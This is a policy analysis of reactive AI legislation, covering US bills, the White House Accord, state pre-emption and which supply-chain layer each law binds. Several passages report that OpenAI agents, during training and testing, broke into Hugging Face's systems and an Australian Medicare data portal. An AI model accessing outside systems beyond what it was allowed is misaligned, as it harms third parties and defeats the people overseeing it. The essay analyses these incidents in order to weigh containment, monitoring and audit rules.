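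Under the MONITOR Act as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release would not have needed approval. The SAFE draft would require testing before internal use, but in this case the testing was the problem. OpenAI was running the kind of evaluation that legislators want, but in an environment that could not contain the model. Requiring more testing would be dangerous without also requiring containment during the tests.

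The SAFE draft deals with this indirectly, by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face could have claimed compensation with less proof of what OpenAI did wrong, and OpenAI would have had a financial reason to build stronger test environments. The rule would apply even to a developer whose model had no users, unlike nearly all the laws on deepfakes or chatbots.

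### State laws and the chances of passage

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents. Its targets included the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. States could still have regulated how people deploy and use AI and kept their laws protecting minors. The bill would in effect have split the supply chain, with the federal government responsible for model developers and the states for most of the layers below.

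Trahan's November 19 revision abandons this and would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, overriding only weaker ones. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking, and that neither the MONITOR Act nor the SAFE draft would override stronger state laws.

All of these bills have little time left, because pending bills lapse when the current term of Congress ends in early January. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that the parts of the original package could go to a vote together in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the term ends.

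The new Congress will probably be more receptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses, with margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu will also be part of the House leadership. But President Trump can veto its bills, and he has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

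Even if lawmakers voted quickly, most of the SAFE draft would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers at least a year to publish their frameworks.

### The White House Accord

Trump preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29 he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company is supposed to have four layers of control:

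1. internal monitoring of its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), during training as well as deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and problems get fixed;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The Accord's first layer closely matches the Hugging Face breach. Companies promise to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", including during training, which is when OpenAI's agents first got online. By covering training, the Accord goes further up the supply chain than almost any statute written after an incident. The quoted text does not mention the breach, but *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes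 a series of hacks by OpenAI agents as one reason for the public anxiety that preceded the Accord.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document containing these promises creates no legal requirement or penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". The document also doesn't specify what an auditor has to test, so a company could hire a friendly auditor, give it an easy task and claim to have kept its promises.

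In early December the White House's SI Force, named after the "super intelligence" of the Accord, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. There is no sign of a penalty for missing the deadline. The government can pressure a laboratory by means outside the Accord, as it did with Anthropic in June. The deadline will change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had promised independent evaluation before they signed the Accord.

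The best argument for the Accord is that it took effect at once, while Congress was still debating drafts. It also leaves the technical details to people who can change them quickly, and its text leaves room for legislators to turn the four layers into law later. Schiff, however, told a technology conference in October that there was "too much profit motive" and too much of a collective action problem for companies to police themselves, MeriTalk reported. For example, a laboratory that pauses a training run to repair its test environment loses time to rivals that keep training.

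The breach only partly supports Schiff's argument. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its models contained, and afterwards it delayed training runs and tightened its controls, although this hampered its research somewhat. But it acted after the harm, and it had missed the signs in May, which an outside auditor might have noticed. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for frontier developers, warned in the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

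### Australia and the missing statute

Another outside victim was Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent breached one of its data portals in June, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government was considering tougher rules in November, but it does not appear to have enacted any in response to the breach by early December.

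No legislature is known to have passed a statute because a model acted on its own in 2026. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 ten days before Hugging Face reported the intrusion, so the law was not a response to that report. The Grok scandal helped bring about the EU's ban on sexual image systems, but in that case users had asked Grok for the images.

Five months without a statute is too short a time to conclude that incidents of this kind cannot produce one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took 19 months from the school cases to the president's signature. At the same pace, a law prompted by the Hugging Face breach would be signed in February 2028.

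### The five questions

No legislature has enacted a statute in response to the breach, so the answer to all five questions is no for enacted law. The pending bills and the Accord come much closer to the rules against catastrophic risk.

| Question | Pending bills | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the model developer in that role? | The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE proposals would; the Kill Switch Act would bind only companies that offer a system to others | It is addressed to developers but does not legally bind them |
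| Does it apply during training? | The SAFE draft would allow limits on growth in capabilities, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend development | Yes, as a promise to monitor models |
| Does it require evaluation before release? | The MONITOR and SAFE proposals would; the FRONTIER Act would rely on developers' frameworks, with federal minimum requirements | No, it promises outside assessment of controls but does not tie it to a release |
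| Does it use a compute or capability threshold? | The FRONTIER Act uses 10^26 operations, and the Kill Switch Act uses $100 million in computing costs | No |
| Does it address catastrophic harm? | Yes, although the Kill Switch Act also covers smaller disasters, and the Stop Rogue AI Act offers only guidelines | Yes, including cyber, biological and chemical threats |

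## Why reactive laws reach some layers and not others

The table below compares the measures described so far. Its fifth column lists which of the five questions (on the developer, training, evaluation, thresholds and catastrophe) have the answer yes for each measure.

| Measure | Trigger | Who has duties | When they apply | Yes to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Fake nudes of pupils, 2023 | Users, distributors | On publication, or after a removal request | None | In force |
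| State election deepfake laws | Biden robocall for California's AB 2839; otherwise unclear | Mostly users | On publication | None | Mostly in force; courts struck down two in California and one in Hawaii |
| ELVIS Act | "Heart on My Sleeve", possibly | Users, distributors, makers of tools that imitate particular people | On publication or distribution | Developer, only for such tools | In force |
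| SB 243 and the New York, Washington and Oregon chatbot laws | Sewell Setzer's death, for SB 243 | Deployers | While the service runs | None | In force in California and New York; elsewhere from January 2027 |
| Adam's Law | Adam Raine's death | Deployers | Before release and while the service runs | Evaluation | Enacted; main duties from July 2027 |
| EU ban on sexual image systems | Grok, very probably | Tool makers, deployers, business users | On market release or use | None clearly | In force |
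| British offence on tools for child abuse images | None identified | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies one | From the making of the tool | Developer and training, only for such tools | Apparently enacted, perhaps not in force |
| California's AB 621 | None identified | Deepfake pornography services and their suppliers | While the service runs | None | In force |
| Marking rules in California and the EU | None identified | Tool makers, deployers | When a generator makes output | None | In force |
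| China's measures on human-like AI (draft text) | None cited | Deployers | Training, launch and operation | Evaluation; training, if the deployer does it | Final version apparently in force |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | None | Model developers | Partly before release | Developer, threshold, catastrophe; the others in part | In force in California; elsewhere from 2027 and 2028 |
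| EU systemic-risk rules | ChatGPT's launch, not a harmful incident | Model developers | From training on | All five | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | Claude Mythos, probably | Federal agencies | Before release | Threshold; catastrophe in part | In force, voluntary for companies |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | A reported jailbreak | Anthropic | After release | Developer; catastrophe in part | Withdrawn after 18 days |
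| NO FAKES bill | None identified | Users, distributors, makers of replica tools | On publication or distribution | Developer, only for such tools | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| Danish likeness bill | None identified | Users, distributors | On publication | None | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown of Anthropic's models, probably | Large deployers | While a system is on offer | Threshold, catastrophe | In committee |
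| FRONTIER Act | Mostly drafted before the Hugging Face breach | Model developers | From training on | Developer, threshold, catastrophe; the others in part | In committee, under revision |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Hugging Face breach | Nobody | Never | None, guidelines only | Announced |
| MONITOR Act and SAFE draft | Several incidents | Model developers | Before release; in the SAFE draft, also during training | Developer, evaluation, catastrophe; training in the SAFE draft | Bill and discussion draft |
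| White House Accord | Hacks by OpenAI's agents, in part | Six companies, by promise | From training on | Training and catastrophe, as promises | Voluntary |

Among the enacted laws with a clear link to an incident, only Adam's Law gets a yes to any question. Forecasts, test results and a product launch prompted the statutes with the most yeses. Several incidents in 2026 directly involved model developers, and the responses do cover developers, but so far they consist of bills, an invitation, a promise and an order that lasted 18 days.

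Legislators also seem to move up the supply chain when they return to a subject. California required a crisis protocol in SB 243, and a year later it required tests before release. The United States responded to fake nudes with a law on posting and hosting them, and Europe later banned the systems that make them.

### A wider count of AI laws

The measures in the table drew wide attention, so they may not be typical. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), allows a broader check. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative have coded more than 1,000 AGORA documents by the actors, sectors and risks they cover.

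The project also divides an AI system's life into six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* reports that the documents mention risks most often at the deployment and operation stages, and less often at the stage where developers collect and process data. The initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stage* adds that risks specific to frontier AI tend to get little coverage or to be covered at only a few stages.

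These results are rough, partly because a language model coded the documents and tended to count a document as covering a subject whenever it used governance language, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*. Most of the documents are American proposals, and most proposals fail. Of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, only 131 became law, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). AGORA also typically leaves out general laws that happen to affect AI, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). It would therefore omit the caller ID statute used against the Biden robocall, and it probably understates how many duties fall on users and distributors.

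The coding doesn't record whether an incident prompted a document. If AI policy in general concentrates on the later stages, reactive laws may be fairly typical, and incidents would explain less of the pattern than they seem to.

### Do laws follow the visible actor?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters change public policy, defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or suggests that worse could follow, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. The school deepfakes and the robocall fit this definition well. If such events also direct attention to whoever caused them, the resulting laws are likely to bind the person or company that the public can see.

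Most cases in the table fit this explanation. The visible culprit was a classmate in the school cases and a chatbot company in the suicide cases. In the Grok case, it was a company that made and ran the product, and the resulting ban covers products. After OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, legislators introduced bills on model developers. The robocall fits less well because ElevenLabs' role became public, but the state election laws still did not regulate companies like it.

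Focusing events explain the timing of laws better than their content. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described how advocates keep proposals ready and attach them to whichever problem comes along. The AI Kill Switch Act is an example, since it was written before its sponsors could have known about the breach they cited. States that copied SB 243 also regulated the same layer, regardless of what had happened locally.

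Rules can also arise without a triggering event. Rob DeLeo's *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2016) examines how governments respond to problems whose main harm has not yet happened, and stresses the role of indicators. The frontier laws developed this way. California's legislators had seen experiments with pathogens and toxic molecules, but no cases of people being harmed.

### Do legal limits steer drafters?

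The First Amendment and Section 230 affect which American laws survive in court, but they explain much less about why drafters impose so few duties on model developers. Section 230 gives states a reason to place duties on companies other than social networks, and a duty to test a model is easier to defend than a ban on deceptive videos. If drafters chose which layer to regulate mainly to avoid litigation, more laws would bind developers.

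Europe has neither of these obstacles, but the Danish bill and the EU ban also leave training alone.

Jurisdiction may matter more, because a state has a stronger claim to regulate a chatbot offered to its residents than a training run elsewhere. But it is not decisive, since California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that bind frontier developers.

### Did developers push the duties downstream?

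Some companies have tried to influence which layers the laws reach. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, was a key opponent of California's SB 1047, according to Pluribus News, and argues for regulating how AI is used instead of how it is developed. OpenAI, Google and IBM support the NO FAKES bill, which has a safe harbour for makers of general tools.

However, the largest laboratories have not opposed every rule on development. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. This support is only limited evidence that they accept such rules, because a company may back a mild federal law to replace stricter state ones. But technology companies also fought AB 1064, a strict rule on deployers. A laboratory with its own chatbot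 is itself a deployer, so it gains little from moving duties to deployers.

Lobbying probably explains how strict these laws are better than it explains which layer they regulate. Legislators removed the audit requirements from both SB 243 and SB 53, but SB 243 still applied to operators and SB 53 to developers.

### Is a downstream duty simply the right remedy?

Legislators may be putting duties where the harm arises, in which case the pattern needs no political explanation. An image model's ability to draw a human body has many lawful uses, and it does harm only when someone uses it to make and share, for example, a fake nude of a classmate. Only the website hosting the picture can take it down. A compute threshold would not help the classmate, because it would miss most image generators. For this kind of harm, most of the "no" entries in the table are reasonable.

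The argument is weaker when harm appears downstream but begins in training. Sycophancy is the clearest example. It comes from the laboratory's training, but Adam's Law places the whole duty on the company that runs the chatbot. In this case, an actor's visibility is a better predictor of whom the law regulates than the origin of the harm.

In other cases the two explanations are hard to separate, because the company closest to a harm is usually the one that parents and reporters can identify. Together they explain most of the table. Lobbying and constitutional limits mainly affect how strict a law is and whether it lasts.

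### The case for regulating use

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) sets out Andreessen Horowitz's position that the law should regulate how people use AI, not how developers build it. Perault compares this to the law on hammer attacks, which punishes the attacker and has no special regime for making hammers, and to internet law, which applied to browsers and websites but not to the underlying protocols. He argues that rules triggered by a model's mathematics don't protect consumers directly, because fraud and the sharing of intimate images are harmful whatever tool the offender used. He adds that startups, unlike large companies, can't assign dozens of lawyers to such rules. He would rather train prosecutors and enforce existing laws.

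The robocall case partly supports him, since the main penalty came from an older telephone law, but the Hugging Face breach does not. Nobody was using a product when OpenAI's models broke in, and a hammer cannot act without a user. Existing institutions may also lack the expertise this approach requires. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes them as poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

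Rules on use can also burden far more people than rules on development. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. A company advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the network's algorithm helps decide who sees the ad. The paper adds that a company using a model can seldom detect a tendency to deceive that the model acquired in training.

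### The case for regulating frontier firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply frontier rules to companies based on their size. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general AI models. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

Some writers compare AI laboratories to banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product. But a bank's safe product can quickly become risky if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole institution. An AI laboratory can likewise create danger without releasing anything, for example by letting a foreign government steal a secret training method or by failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

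Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to triggers based on training computation or dangerous abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Using more computation when a model answers a question also improves its answers without adding to its training computation. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid these problems but give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

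A firm-based rule would have covered OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face breach, regardless of the research model's size or whether OpenAI meant to release it. But under a spending threshold, a laboratory that spent $50 million distilling a rival's model could end up with dangerous abilities and no duties. Combining triggers reduces this problem. The FRONTIER Act does so to some extent, using computation to identify frontier developers and company size to set their heavier duties.

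Lawfare describes a related proposal for a self-regulatory organisation, which the executive branch has been considering. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and could appeal to a government supervisor and then to federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the organisation or that the organisation would stifle innovation. The proposal relies on careful design of its governance and government supervision to address these concerns, which seems sensible but is difficult in practice.

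### The case for liability along the whole chain

In 2024 more than 300 experts signed an open letter, "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain", asking governments to punish anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them, and to place requirements on software developers and distributors (PR Newswire, *More Than 300 International Experts Release Open Letter*). The Ban Deepfakes coalition, whose members include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wanted everyone involved in producing and distributing deepfakes to be liable. The Future of Life Institute (2024), another member, says this includes AI developers and deployers.

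*AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams* makes a similar proposal for fraud victims, arguing that shared liability would reach the beginning of the supply chain. This could help victims when the person who made a deepfake is anonymous or has no money.

The main objection to holding a laboratory liable is that it can't see what customers several steps away do with its model. Limiting liability to companies that fail to take reasonable precautions would partly answer this objection, much as the EU ban's safeguards test does. A laboratory that published its model's weights could still face claims over a version that someone else altered.

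A law can bind model developers and still address only the harm that prompted it. Even a perfect liability rule for deepfakes, for example, would do little about catastrophic risk. It would give developers a reason to remove nude photographs from their training data, but no reason to test whether their models can help someone make a pathogen.

### What federal pre-emption would spare

Congress could write the present pattern into law through federal pre-emption, by which national law overrides state law. It would bar states from regulating how companies develop models but let them keep their laws on chatbots and deepfakes. A broader attempt at pre-emption failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

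That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a pre-emption law that would exempt child-safety protections. This exemption covers only the draft law, so the order does not stop the task force from challenging a state's chatbot law. The order has no exemption for deepfake laws.

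The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends different limits on state law for different layers. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or to penalise developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. They could still enforce generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and prevent fraud.

According to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, this preserves child-safety laws. A general ban on child sexual abuse material is clearly safe. Adam's Law is less clearly safe because it applies specifically to companion chatbots. State laws on deepfakes of adults would probably survive if they punish whoever publishes the fake under general rules. But a company that sells a voice-cloning tool could argue that the third-party clause protects it from the ELVIS Act. The framework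 could therefore weaken rules on tool makers as well as on training.

Congress has not adopted the framework. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. The override could have included the three state frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state measures in court.

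*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which followed in July, draws the boundary more carefully. Section 9 bars state disclosure, audit and reporting rules only for catastrophic risk. It lets states regulate deployers and users as long as they impose no duties on developers over training, evaluation or release. The exemption for laws that protect minors lacks this condition. A state could apparently require a developer to test its model for sexual conversations with children, but not to publish its tests for biological weapons.

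Utah's HB 286, for example, would have required large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors could use, a child protection plan. Under Section 9, the child protection requirement would probably have survived, but not the safety plan requirement. The White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the state Senate despite its protections for children, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

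The bill's author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This division is sensible if Congress passes rules on catastrophic risk. If Congress bars state rules first, nobody in the United States will regulate the model developer layer until federal rules pass.

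Industry groups argue that differing state laws are costly, especially for small companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that pre-empting these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions.

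Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would spare stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". If a state law required faster incident reports than the federal law but weaker audits, a court might have to compare the two provision by provision.

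### Do downstream laws make upstream ones easier to pass?

Chatbot laws could help by creating a profession of AI auditors, though frontier developers will probably benefit more from California's rules on auditors' conduct and independence than from auditors' experience with children's chatbots. Illinois's yearly audits of frontier developers begin in 2028, while Adam's Law doesn't require audits of existing chatbots in California until 2029. The two kinds of audit also require different technical knowledge.

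Definitions transfer even less. A definition of a companion chatbot or an intimate image doesn't help a legislator define a frontier model, and the state frontier laws borrowed mostly from one another. The EU is a partial exception, because its image ban uses the AI Act's definition of a provider and the AI Office supervises some of the same companies under both sets of rules.

Court rulings may matter more. xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban could show how far the First Amendment protects a company's choices about what its model generates. A narrow win for Minnesota would help states defend other product rules, but a broad ruling that design choices are protected speech would help companies challenge frontier laws too. A weak deepfake statute could therefore make other AI laws harder to defend.

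Reactive laws do not seem to use up all of a legislature's attention. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and SB 243 two weeks apart in 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act six weeks after that state's companion law took effect. The case for distraction is stronger in Congress, which has passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act but no frontier statute, though disagreement over pre-emption probably explains more of that delay.

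A greater danger is that Congress could spare downstream laws as part of a bargain to pre-empt state rules on model development. Members who would not vote to cancel protections for children may be more willing to bar those rules if the bill leaves the protections alone.
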